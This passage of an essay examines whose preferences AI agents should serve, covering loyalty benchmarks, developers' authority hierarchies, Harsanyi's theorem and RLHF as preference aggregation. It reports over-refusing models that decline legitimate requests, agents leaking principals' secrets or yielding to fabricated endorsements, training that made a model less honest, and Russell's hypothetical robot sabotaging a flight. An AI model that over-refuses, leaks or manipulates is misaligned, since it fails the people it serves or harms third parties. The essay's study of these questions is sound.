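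Li and Shi illustrate the possible failures with the sale of a used car. The seller is asking $15,000, would accept $12,000, and doesn't want the buyer to know her minimum or how keen she is to sell. The agent can fail by revealing her minimum, giving in to an offer of $11,500, remarking that she seems motivated, or including confidential information in a listing it drafts for her. Other items test whether the agent protects the confidences of third parties, such as witnesses. An agent can also fail by refusing the seller's own reasonable requests, such as summarising her notes, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

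In their main comparison, Li and Shi tested 13 models on a core of 36 items. They ran each item under three system prompts, one of which gave no instructions about loyalty, and repeated all the tests five times. Nine models formed a "selective" group that mostly resisted the counterparty and still followed legitimate requests. Three (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B) formed an "over-refusing" group, and GLM-4.6 fell between the two groups with a failure rate of 46 per cent. Li and Shi also wrote new items after they finished training their own models, and used 24 of them as a check.

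| Group | Failure rate, core items | Refused a legitimate request: core / new items | Leaked a secret: core / new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 5.5 to 19.5% | 14% / 9% | 12% / 18% |
| Over-refusing | 53.6 to 75.3% | 67% / 82% | 3% / 1% |

The over-refusing models kept secrets very well, but mainly because they declined to do the work. The selective models were far more useful but leaked a secret in nearly one in five conversations on the new items. The three over-refusing models already failed often without any loyalty instructions, so the prompts didn't create the problem. But Li and Shi didn't test the same models on ordinary tasks with a single user, so the cause may be general caution rather than the presence of a counterparty. Some of the results are also dated, since OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

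Li and Shi tried to improve loyalty with a prompt of seven rules, which included treating the counterparty as a stranger whose claims the agent can't verify. In single runs, the prompt cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25 to 12 per cent. Claude-Sonnet's rate rose from 19 to 22 per cent, and the over-refusing models generally got worse. The rules also caused agents to mistake the principal for the stranger. In a separate set of 12 probes, agents refused the principal's own cooperative request 9 times. Labelling each message with its speaker reduced this to 3.

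Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off between leaking and over-refusing is a structural limit. They trained small models in repeated rounds, applied reinforcement learning and used four times as much data, but no version did well on both counts. This shows that several methods failed on models with 8 billion parameters, not that every method must fail. In their own results, both kinds of failure became rarer for Llama-3.1-8B between the second and fourth rounds of training. Its leaks fell from 9 to 6 out of 108 trials and its refusals from 20 to 17, although these are single runs. Bojie Li also has a commercial interest in the problem, because he works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes for customers.

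Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, published in September, report more progress. Their collection has 10,298 samples from 42 kinds of situation, and it tests whether agents resist manipulation as well as whether they leak. GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget while negotiating a rental, and in other cases it changed its financial advice in response to fabricated endorsements. To reduce leaks, Huang and colleagues trained small models with the reward

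R = U − 0.5L,

where U is progress on the principal's task and L is the share of exploitable information that an opponent could recover from the reply, weighted by how serious each leak is. Both run from 0 to 1. A reply that completes the task and leaks nothing earns 1, one that completes it and leaks everything earns 0.5, and a refusal that leaks nothing earns 0. A model therefore can't earn a good score by staying silent. The trained 8-billion-parameter models leaked 31 to 44 percentage points less per reply, and their scores for task progress rose by up to 11 points. A 4-billion-parameter model also did better on PrincipalBench than an earlier model twice its size.

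These results are evidence against a fixed trade-off, but weaker evidence than they appear. Huang and colleagues constructed their cases so that the agent never needs the private information to complete the task, so keeping it secret has little effect on the outcome. In real negotiations, a fact that weakens someone's position can also be the basis for a deal. A tenant who hides that she can move only in June might miss a flat that is free only in June.

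Neither project's main scores measure what the people on the other side lose, except in PrincipalBench's items on confidences. Those losses may be considerable if training for loyalty also makes agents less honest. Li and Shi report that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and found that this training had contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic removed it for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Li and Shi treat this as another instance of their own trade-off, but it seems to be a different one, between loyalty and honesty, and it matters more to third parties.

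### Whom developers tell their models to obey

Companies that sell AI models have to decide whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document in which the company describes how its models should behave, sets out an order of authority:

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's published rules and detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation |
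| System | OpenAI, in its rules or in messages to the model | Root |
| Developer | The business or programmer building a product on the model | Root and system |
| User | The person using the product | Root, system and developer |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults for matters such as style | Any of the above, even by implication |
| No authority | Quoted text, web pages and the output of other programs | The model ignores such instructions unless a higher level gives them authority |

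This order comes from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and did not mention a change to the order in its summary of either update.

Third parties have no level of authority of their own. If the villagers email the club's agent asking it to cancel the booking, the agent should treat the email as information and has no duty to obey it. The villagers' protection comes from the root rules, which are mostly prohibitions on actions such as contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. OpenAI has therefore adopted something close to the user-serving view, with limits.

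But "user" is ambiguous in that view, because the developer outranks the person typing. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude and trusts that those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive in an open market. Competition can protect customers who are free to leave, but it does little for residents who have to use the council's only booking service, and nothing for the villagers, who were never customers.

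Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar but looser order. Anthropic normally gets the most trust, then operators (the businesses that build on the model), then users, though the company says this is not a strict hierarchy. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests, and Claude need not do everything Anthropic asks. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else as information, but should still treat those people with consideration. This leaves more to the model's judgement than OpenAI's document does, which may help third parties but makes the model's behaviour harder to predict and check. Both companies also have rules for contested topics, which raise separate questions about neutrality.

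Even a perfectly obedient model serves its user on terms that the developer can revise. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi observed that the February 2025 version had moved every rule inside the order of authority, so whoever held the top level could change the rest. OpenAI has since placed the root rules above system messages, and nothing in a conversation can now override them, but the company still writes those rules.

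### Harmful users and powerful users

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argued against making a machine loyal to one person. He imagined a robot whose owner has forgotten that her wedding anniversary falls on the same evening as an important dinner. The robot solves her problem by arranging a computer malfunction that delays her guest's plane and everyone else on it. Russell proposed instead that machines should weigh the preferences of everyone they affect.

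A defender can reply that tampering with aircraft is illegal, so a loyal robot with a rule against breaking the law would have looked for another solution. That answers the aircraft example but not the general problem. Legislators write laws for people, who are also restrained by conscience, fear of disgrace and the limits of what they can do in a day. A machine guided only by its owner's wishes and the letter of the law has none of these restraints, and it can search continuously for lawful ways to benefit its owner that harm strangers. The objection therefore becomes more serious as machines become more capable, unless lawmakers can keep up with them.

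Some users also have harmful aims, as Roff's misanthrope does. OpenAI recognises this problem in its category of "harmful instructions", where a model could do damage by obeying. It has the model refuse specific categories of request, such as help with making a bomb. Fiduciary law has comparable limits, since a lawyer may not help a client commit a crime. Such limits require somebody other than the user to judge some ends unacceptable. But they require much less agreement than a full account of the good of the town, because people who could never agree on how to weigh a library against a sports ground can still agree that nobody should burn down either. The tobacco company is still a hard case, because its plan is lawful and many people will die from its products. Someone who holds this view has to say that preventing those deaths is a job for legislators.

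Even if no user breaks the law, equal loyalty to every user doesn't give users equal power. A property developer who can afford a thousand capable agents will get more from the planning office than a tenant with one. Would-be autocrats have always needed clerks, soldiers and engineers, some of whom might refuse to cooperate. If loyal machines can do that work, this check on power disappears. OpenAI says in the *Model Spec* that it won't allow anyone to use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. The promise is valuable, but it protects people only if the company keeps it.

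A machine that judges its users' aims would not clearly be safer here, because whoever trained its judgement would hold the power instead. The most promising reply is that a machine could serve its user in almost everything but refuse to help anyone escape the courts, elections and other institutions. This refusal is consistent with the view, because its case for partial agents depends on those institutions continuing to provide impartiality.

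### Whether other people's values are also dangerous

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a problem that affects machines whether or not they are loyal to their users. He began with a claim he associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values tends to produce a worthless or horrible future. The usual reason is that two sets of values can agree in familiar cases but differ in extreme ones. A powerful optimiser searches far beyond the familiar cases, so the best outcome according to one set of values may be no better than a random outcome according to the other.

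Carlsmith pointed out that this argument also applies to people, whose values differ slightly from one another. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each find the other's ideal universe almost worthless. Yudkowsky gives a future spent in "experience machines", without contact with reality, as an example of lost value, but some of Carlsmith's friends would accept such a future. If slightly wrong values are disastrous, each person should fear a machine that perfectly serves somebody else. By the same reasoning, people should distrust their own future selves, whose values may have shifted after reading a book or falling in love.

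Carlsmith didn't endorse this conclusion, and he thinks that many people would do far better with such power than an AI system with alien goals. He wanted to show what the premises imply unless some further consideration blocks the conclusion. The conclusion might be avoided if people's values would converge after enough reflection, but Carlsmith replied that this is a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Many values are also partial, so even after reflection each person may still want what is good for themselves.

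The town example is one test of how far the premise holds. If the machine serves a footballer who values a + 2b, a reader who values 2a + b is in the same position as the council with the swapped weights. With diminishing returns, the reader still gets about 80 per cent of her best result. If the footballer cares only about the sports ground, the reader gets about 45 per cent. So how much one person loses when the machine serves another depends on how different their values are, and on whether the best outcomes for one leave much for the other. The argument about extremes assumes a much larger range of possible outcomes than a town budget provides, and nobody knows how human values would compare across that range.

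Carlsmith concludes that alignment is partly a problem about the balance of power. People have never shared a single utility function, and they live together tolerably because checks and balances prevent them from finding out what any one person would do as an all-powerful dictator. This favours many machines serving many users over one machine that controls everybody's future, even if its designers meant it to be just.

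A reader of the essay objected that if its argument implies that adding powerful agents with different values is bad for everyone already here, it also implies that ordinary population growth is bad. Most people don't think a world of 8 billion is worse for them than one of 800 million, even though each of them has a smaller share of the power. The comparison is a good reason not to fear different values in themselves, but new people arrive with roughly the same abilities as everyone else, and they need to trade and cooperate. Carlsmith noted that a world of many AI systems could still treat people badly if nearly all the power belonged to agents indifferent to them. Similarly, a town in which every machine is loyal to its user could still treat residents without a machine badly.

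## The view that the machine should combine everyone's preferences

A town could avoid leaving anyone without a machine by giving every resident a share in the same one. The council would no longer have to say what makes a town good. It would have the machine estimate how much each resident wants each plan, enter those figures in a formula that treats all residents alike, and adopt the plan with the highest total. The figures are subjective because they depend on people's attitudes. If this works, a goal based on attitudes can still be an impartial standard, since the machine could show any resident whose preferred plan was not adopted that it counted her wishes the same way as everyone else's.

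### Choosing with an equal chance of being anyone

The best-known argument for the view comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he distinguished between a person's "subjective" and "ethical" preferences. Her subjective preferences are her actual ones, which usually favour herself and the people close to her. Her ethical preferences are those she would have if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the society, with that person's tastes and circumstances. A footballer may want all 100 units for the sports ground. But if she might turn out to be any resident, she has to consider what the library is worth to someone who loves reading, instead of judging it by her own boredom with books.

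Such a choice is a gamble, so Harsanyi applied expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational gambling. In this theory, each outcome has a number, its utility, and a rational person picks the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Someone with an equal chance of being any resident therefore ranks plans by the average of the residents' utilities. If the number of residents is fixed, ranking plans by the sum gives the same order.

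Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment and reached a different answer. Rawls argued that people who didn't know their place in society would make the worst position as good as possible. Suppose a town has equal numbers of readers and players. One plan is worth 0.9 to each reader and 0.45 to each player, and another is worth 0.6 to each reader and 0.7 to each player. Harsanyi's chooser takes the first plan, with an average of 0.675 against 0.65, while Rawls's takes the second. Both choosers are impartial, so not knowing one's place isn't enough to settle how to combine people's interests. That also requires a view about how much risk to accept.

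Ordinary people don't seem to treat choosing between risky payoffs and choosing between income distributions as the same problem. *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006) used a questionnaire to compare how people rank the two. The rankings differed in important and systematic ways, whatever the respondents' cultural background. Harsanyi could reply that he was describing how a rational and impartial person would choose, but the result still weakens any claim that his formula merely states what everybody already believes.

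### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument in the 1955 paper doesn't ask anyone to imagine being someone else. It concerns a fixed group of people and makes three assumptions:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. The ranking is complete and consistent, has no sudden jumps, and doesn't change when the same chance of some third outcome is added to both sides.
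2. The overall ranking, which says what is better for the group, obeys the same axioms.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (Economists call this the Pareto principle.)

It follows that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where every weight is greater than zero. None of the assumptions mentions addition, so the sum looks like a trick. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that shows where it comes from.

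Ann and Bob will each receive a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best, which score 1, and coconuts least, which score 0. Ann's score for an apple is a, meaning that an apple is exactly as good for her as a chance a of a banana and otherwise a coconut. Bob's score for a strawberry is s. On the overall scale, two bananas score 1 and two coconuts score 0. The proof then has three steps:

1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good.
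2. Each result has a probability of one half, so the halves cancel. The value of "apple and strawberry" must equal the value of "apple and coconut" plus the value of "coconut and strawberry".
3. In "apple and coconut", Bob has his worst fruit whatever Ann gets, so only her scale matters. Its value is a × w, where w is the overall value of Ann having a banana while Bob has a coconut. The value of "coconut and strawberry" is likewise s × v, where v is the overall value of Bob having the banana and Ann the coconut.

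The value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is therefore aw + sv. The addition comes from the laws of probability. But the proof doesn't determine w, the value of pleasing Ann at Bob's expense, and neither person's preferences could determine it.

Critics have questioned the second assumption. Suppose one place is left on the town's junior team and two children want it equally. Either choice is equally good, so by the axioms a coin toss is no better than handing the place to one of them. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected that the toss is better because it gives each child a fair chance. Harsanyi later replied that the lottery of birth had already given each child an equal chance of being born as either one. By that reasoning, an official who always gave the place to his nephew would also be excused, provided the total was the same.

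### The scale that the theorem leaves open

Suppose again that readers and players are equally numerous, and the council is considering three plans. Readers score the library at 1, a mix at 0.6 and the sports ground at 0, while players score them at 0, 0.7 and 1. The 0.6 means a reader likes the mix as much as a 60 per cent chance of the library and a 40 per cent chance of the sports ground.

| Plan | Readers | Players | Sum | Readers' numbers × 10 | New sum |
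|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Mix | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Sports ground | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mix has the highest total. If the programmer multiplies the readers' numbers by 10, the library has the highest total instead, although the new numbers represent the same preferences, including those between gambles. The mix comes first only if one unit on the readers' scale counts for between 0.5 and 1.75 units on the players' scale. Below that range the sports ground comes first, and above it the library does.

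As Greaves points out, Harsanyi's theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. A council that counts each reader ten times satisfies all three of his assumptions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality. Under this principle, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The principle makes sense only if one can already compare different people's levels of well-being. The equal-chance argument also depends on such comparisons, because a footballer who imagines being a reader must decide how a reader's pleasure compares with her own.

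The table lists five ways to set a common scale, four of them from Harsanyi and from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's survey of ways to measure well-being.

| Method | How it sets the scale | Value judgement it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | Everyone's best option scores 1 and their worst scores 0 | Everybody has the same amount at stake, even if one person barely cares |
| Noticeable steps | The smallest difference in pleasure that a person can detect counts as 1 | Only pleasure matters, and sensitive people gain more from the same benefit |
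| Bodily measurement | Hormone levels or the firing rates of neurons | The same bodily change is worth the same to everyone, in all circumstances |
| Trade-offs between people | Ask how many people with a small benefit would balance one person with a large one | Benefits to different people add up, which is what the argument was meant to prove |
| Informed sympathy | Estimate how satisfied a person with given traits would be with given resources | The estimator's picture of other minds is good enough to act on |

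The second method goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth, and Ng still defends a version of it in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Harsanyi preferred informed sympathy. His *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) begins with someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. People make such judgements all the time. He proposed that a single function V(A, R) gives the utility of anyone with resources A and psychological traits R. Nobody knows this function, so people use imperfect estimates of it. He accepted that they often get it wrong, especially about people from other cultures, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful.

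I think that is hard to deny, and the town needs only a rough estimate, since the mix is best across a fairly wide range. But Harsanyi admitted that if a group claimed to get great enjoyment from a very esoteric kind of abstract art, he might have no way to tell whether they did or were deceiving themselves. He thought that few public decisions depend on such cases. A dispute between readers and players is uncomfortably close to one, because each group may find the other's pleasures baffling.

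A common scale would still leave the shape of the formula open. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the numbers people reveal through gambles need not measure how well their lives go. Suppose that two people could each have a well-being of 5, or that one could have 10 and the other 0. The totals are equal. But if utility is the square root of well-being, the equal division scores about 4.5 and the unequal one about 3.2, and Harsanyi's theorem then favours helping the worse off. Greaves replied that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is about words. Either way, somebody has to choose the curve before a machine can use it. (Whether satisfying people's preferences is what makes their lives go well is a further matter.)

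None of these judgements is partial in the crude sense. Equal ranges, for example, pass the test of exchanging two residents' names. But they disadvantage people with a great deal at stake. A housebound reader whose only company each week comes from the library gets the same range from 0 to 1 as a player who would be just as happy on the pitch in the next village. She could reasonably ask for a justification, which the theorem doesn't provide.

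### People who disagree about the facts

So far, the residents have disagreed only about what they want. If they also disagree about what is likely to happen, Harsanyi's formula has problems even when they agree on the weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed this for a machine that acts over time on behalf of several people, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrated it with an example about a cake.

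Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which works like a bet on the colour.

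No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum once it has seen the cake can follow that policy. With a weight below one third on Alice, it always gives the cake to Bob. With a weight between one third and two thirds it always splits it, and with a higher one it always gives it to Alice. Critch and Russell proved that a machine whose policy can't be improved for one principal without making it worse for another, as each of them sees it, has to do two things:

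- It judges how well an action serves each principal by that principal's own beliefs.
- It multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that he or she had given to what the machine has since observed.

If the weights start equal and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, so the machine gives Bob nothing. If Alice and Bob had held the same beliefs, their weights would not have changed, and Harsanyi's formula would have been right.

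The same rule could govern the town's budget. If readers expect a wet summer and players a dry one, both might agree to a machine that moves money toward whichever group forecast the weather correctly. After a wet summer, the players would have less influence, although they want the sports ground as much as before. The rule applies evenly to everyone, but it rewards well-informed people, and access to good information is rarely equal.

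Alice and Bob's agreement also may not be worth respecting. Whatever the colour, the bet produces a total of 30 and splitting produces 40. The bet looks better to both of them only because at least one is badly wrong. Greaves reports a similar objection by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. However, a machine that overrides its principals' beliefs may never get their consent. Critch and Russell had in mind nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI system or race to build rival ones, and each nation would compare the offers using its own beliefs. Their theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still don't wish to change their own.

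### Training already combines preferences

Developers of language models combine people's preferences whether or not they mean to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a program fits a score called a reward to their choices, and training pushes the model toward answers with high rewards. The standard statistical model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, assumes that one scale of quality lies behind all the comparisons. The probability of choosing x over y is

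σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and r is the reward. When people disagree, the fitted reward belongs to nobody in particular. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this "the hidden ballot in the loss function".

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) shows that fitting rewards to people's combined preferences ranks the options as a voting rule called Borda count would. An option's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The rewards follow this order because the fitting process matches each option's predicted wins to its actual wins, so an option that wins more often against the same alternatives gets a higher reward.

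Suppose 60 per cent of residents rank the library first, the mix second and the sports ground third, while 40 per cent rank the mix first, the sports ground second and the library third. The library wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, so it scores 0.6. The mix wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with the library and all of those with the sports ground, so it scores an average of 0.7. The mix wins, although most residents prefer the library to it. If the council then drops the sports ground from the list, the library beats the mix by 60 to 40, even though residents still rank the two as they did before.

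The mix is defensible as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last. The dependence on a losing option is harder to defend, because whoever chooses the comparisons could change the town's budget by changing how often a question appears. For example, the library wins if the program picks the two options in each comparison independently and at random, with the sports ground picked less than one time in five and the other two equally often.

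Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much worse off such methods can leave people on average. They gave each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every option, and assumed that each user chooses according to the formula above, using their own utilities multiplied by a number β. When β is 0, users choose at random, and when it is high, they nearly always choose the option they like more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

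Some distortion is unavoidable, because comparisons hide how much people care. Take β = 5. One fifth of the town values the library at 1 and the sports ground at 0, and the rest value the sports ground at 0.1 and the library at 0. The readers choose the library about 99 per cent of the time. The others are nearly indifferent and choose it about 38 per cent of the time. Across the whole town, the library wins almost exactly half its comparisons, so the data show a tie. But the library's average utility is 0.2 and the sports ground's is 0.08. If the list contains many options like the sports ground, a method that sees only one comparison per person has little chance of finding the library. Gölz and colleagues proved that in such cases no method can guarantee a distortion below

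(β/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5.

A rival method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves that bound. It looks for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time, which corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. In the 60–40 town it picks the library, whether or not the sports ground is on the list. RLHF does worse. Its distortion can reach roughly β when β is large, and can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it normally does. If the two options in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion may have no limit. Gölz and colleagues note that the same arithmetic is used in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models that shows new and highly ranked models to voters more often.

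These are worst cases, so they don't show how far any deployed model falls short. The measure also assumes what Harsanyi's theorem left open, by putting everyone's utility on one scale from 0 to 1 and giving everybody the same β. As a result, a resident who answers consistently because she is decisive looks like one who cares more. The best method on this measure can still be hard on minorities. In the 60–40 town, it gives 40 per cent of residents their last choice every time.

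Other researchers have asked which principles a reward should satisfy. Two modest ones are that it should agree with a unanimous preference and with a majority ranking. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a model in which the program scores options only by adding up fixed features, and rewards of this kind can violate even these principles. If the town's machine scored plans on floor area and opening hours alone, it would have to give equal scores to two plans that matched on both, even if every resident preferred one of them. Ge and colleagues devised a rule, based on the work of the social choice theorist Arthur Copeland, that satisfies both principles as far as such features allow. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead allows a correction to each option's score and looks for the smallest corrections that satisfy the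 principles. The size of these corrections measures how far people's preferences are from anything the features can express. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that designers can choose among rules that serve different ideas of fairness. All of these rules count only the people who supplied comparisons, who may be a small and unusual part of the public.

### Two proposals for AI

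Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible* is a version of this view for machines much more capable than today's. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain about what they are and learns about them mainly from how people behave. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off. Where people's preferences conflict, Russell draws on Harsanyi and would have the machine give them equal weight. He therefore faces the problem of putting different people's preferences on a common scale, which he thinks needs more work but doesn't defeat the proposal.

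Yudkowsky made a different proposal in 2004, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree, and it would need stronger agreement to do something than to refrain from it. He meant this partly to stop programmers from deciding the future according to their own opinions.

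In the town, this would remove disputes that rest on mistakes. Some players might vote against the library because they believe that nobody goes there, and they would change their minds if they saw the visitor figures. If everyone's beliefs came to agree, Critch's problem would disappear too. But even full information might not settle a dispute like the one between the two councillors, who already agree on the facts. Yudkowsky's machine does not act where wishes conflict. That is sensible for a machine that could remake the world but less helpful for a budget, because doing nothing leaves last year's division in place and so favours whoever did well from it.

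Somebody also has to choose the path that the extrapolation follows, or a rule for choosing it. A resident may want different things after ten years of reading philosophy than after ten years of raising children, and each version of the resident might regard the other as less wise. Yudkowsky proposed that people's extrapolated wishes should also settle how to extrapolate, but the machine needs an initial method to find out what those wishes are.

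### Cruel and envious preferences

Suppose that each of 1,000 residents would gain 0.01 units of utility from hearing that the library had refused to admit a newcomer's family, and that the family would lose 5. The residents' gains add up to 10, so a machine that counts every preference would turn the family away, persecuting them even though it treats everyone's wishes alike.

Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences. He argued that goodwill toward one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt another out of sadism. *Interpersonal Comparison of Welfare Based on Harsanyi's Equiprobability Model* lists the harm done by antisocial preferences among the assumptions of his model. Russell treats a person's utility as her own well-being plus some multiple of other people's. Similarly to Harsanyi, he would have the machine set that multiple to zero where it is negative.

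This deals with the newcomer's family, but somebody now has to decide which preferences should count, and that decision doesn't come from adding up preferences. The Pareto principle also applies only to the edited preferences, not to the ones people actually have. Sadism is easy to exclude because almost nobody would defend it, but envy and rivalry are harder. If the machine deletes every wish that involves someone else doing worse, it deletes much of the reason for having a sports ground. A player who wants her team to win the league wants the other teams to lose. A family may also want a good school partly so that its children do better than the neighbours'.

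Extrapolation is another possible solution, since cruel people might stop being cruel if they knew their victims better, and perhaps most would. But the family's safety would then depend on a forecast about psychology, whereas Harsanyi's exclusion protects them even if the forecast is wrong.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn people's rankings into a single consistent group ranking and also meet four reasonable conditions, if there are at least three options and at least two people:

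- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x and y, and not on what they think of some third option.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent order. Suppose that one third of the town ranks the options library, mix, sports ground; another third ranks them mix, sports ground, library; and the last third ranks them sports ground, library, mix. Two thirds prefer the library to the mix, two thirds prefer the mix to the sports ground, and two thirds prefer the sports ground to the library, so the group ranking is circular. The Borda count always gives a consistent order, but it breaks the third condition, which is why dropping the sports ground changed the winner.

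Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, because it depends on treating people's preferences as incomparable and on the need to stop them from voting strategically. The first point is right, because a machine with data on how strongly people feel, on a common scale, has more information than Arrow's conditions allow and can add up their preferences. The second is less accurate, since none of Arrow's conditions is about strategy. A separate theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite covers strategic voting, and people can also manipulate a sum by misreporting their preferences. If the readers in the first table reported 0.2 for the mix instead of 0.6, they would cut its total from 1.3 to 0.9, below the other two plans.

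The answer to Arrow therefore depends on the common scale. Suppose the council uses equal ranges and drops the sports ground, the readers' last choice and the players' first. When the scores are rescaled to the two remaining plans, readers give the library 1 and the mix 0, and players give the library 0 and the mix 1. The mix, which had led by 1.3 to 1, now ties with the library. Removing an option that nobody was going to build has again changed the result. A scale that doesn't depend on the list of options, such as Harsanyi's V, avoids this, but it requires the judgements about other minds that equal ranges were meant to make unnecessary.

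### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Eckersley thought that a different group of impossibility theorems posed a worse threat. They come from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. He took the simplest from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It begins with a small population of very happy people and goes round in four steps:

1. Make them all happier still and add a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. This seems no worse.
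2. Even out everyone's welfare at a level slightly above that of the added people. If there are enough of them, this seems at least as good.
3. Raise everybody a little, to a level that is still very low. This is clearly better.
4. Compare the result with the original population. It seems no better, because everyone's life is now only just worth living.

The first three judgements imply that the last population is better than the first, which contradicts the fourth, so no objective function that ranks all outcomes can respect all four. Eckersley argued that learning the function from people doesn't help, because their answers contain the same conflict. He concluded that machines making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have objectives of this kind, and proposed two replacements.

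One replacement is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. He proved that at least two steps in such a circle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others together would settle it. The other replacement gives, for each pair of outcomes, a probability that one is better than the other. In a circle of n judgements at least one must be false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities is 1/n or more. In the example above, the machine must give at least one judgement at least a 25 per cent chance of being false.

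Defenders of adding up preferences can reply that the circle doesn't arise in an ordinary budget, because the town isn't creating people and Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population. They can add that Eckersley only conjectured similar conflicts between almost any competing goals, such as freedom and fairness. Some philosophers also accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, for instance that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a small happy one. Eckersley called it irresponsible to build that into a machine while people disagree so widely. That seems right as a point about politics, but it doesn't show that those philosophers are mistaken.

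A more awkward problem is that an uncertain machine still has to act. If it weights each possible score by its probability and maximises the total, it again has a complete ranking. Eckersley proposed other rules, such as choosing at random among actions that are sufficiently likely to be best, or asking for supervision when no action is clearly ahead, though asking returns the dispute to the people who couldn't resolve it. He also conjectured that powerful machines with uncertain objectives would be much less inclined to disempower people, because certainty makes other agents look like obstacles. He pointed to the role of moral certainty in totalitarian politics, and the idea is plausible, but nobody has proved it.

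His partial order suggests a way to be impartial without a common scale. The machine could rank one plan above another only if no resident thinks it worse and at least one thinks it better. It would reject a plan that wasted half the budget to nobody's benefit. But readers and players disagree about how to rank any two of the library, the mix and the sports ground, so the machine couldn't rank any of the three above another.

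## The view that the machine should follow terms people could agree on

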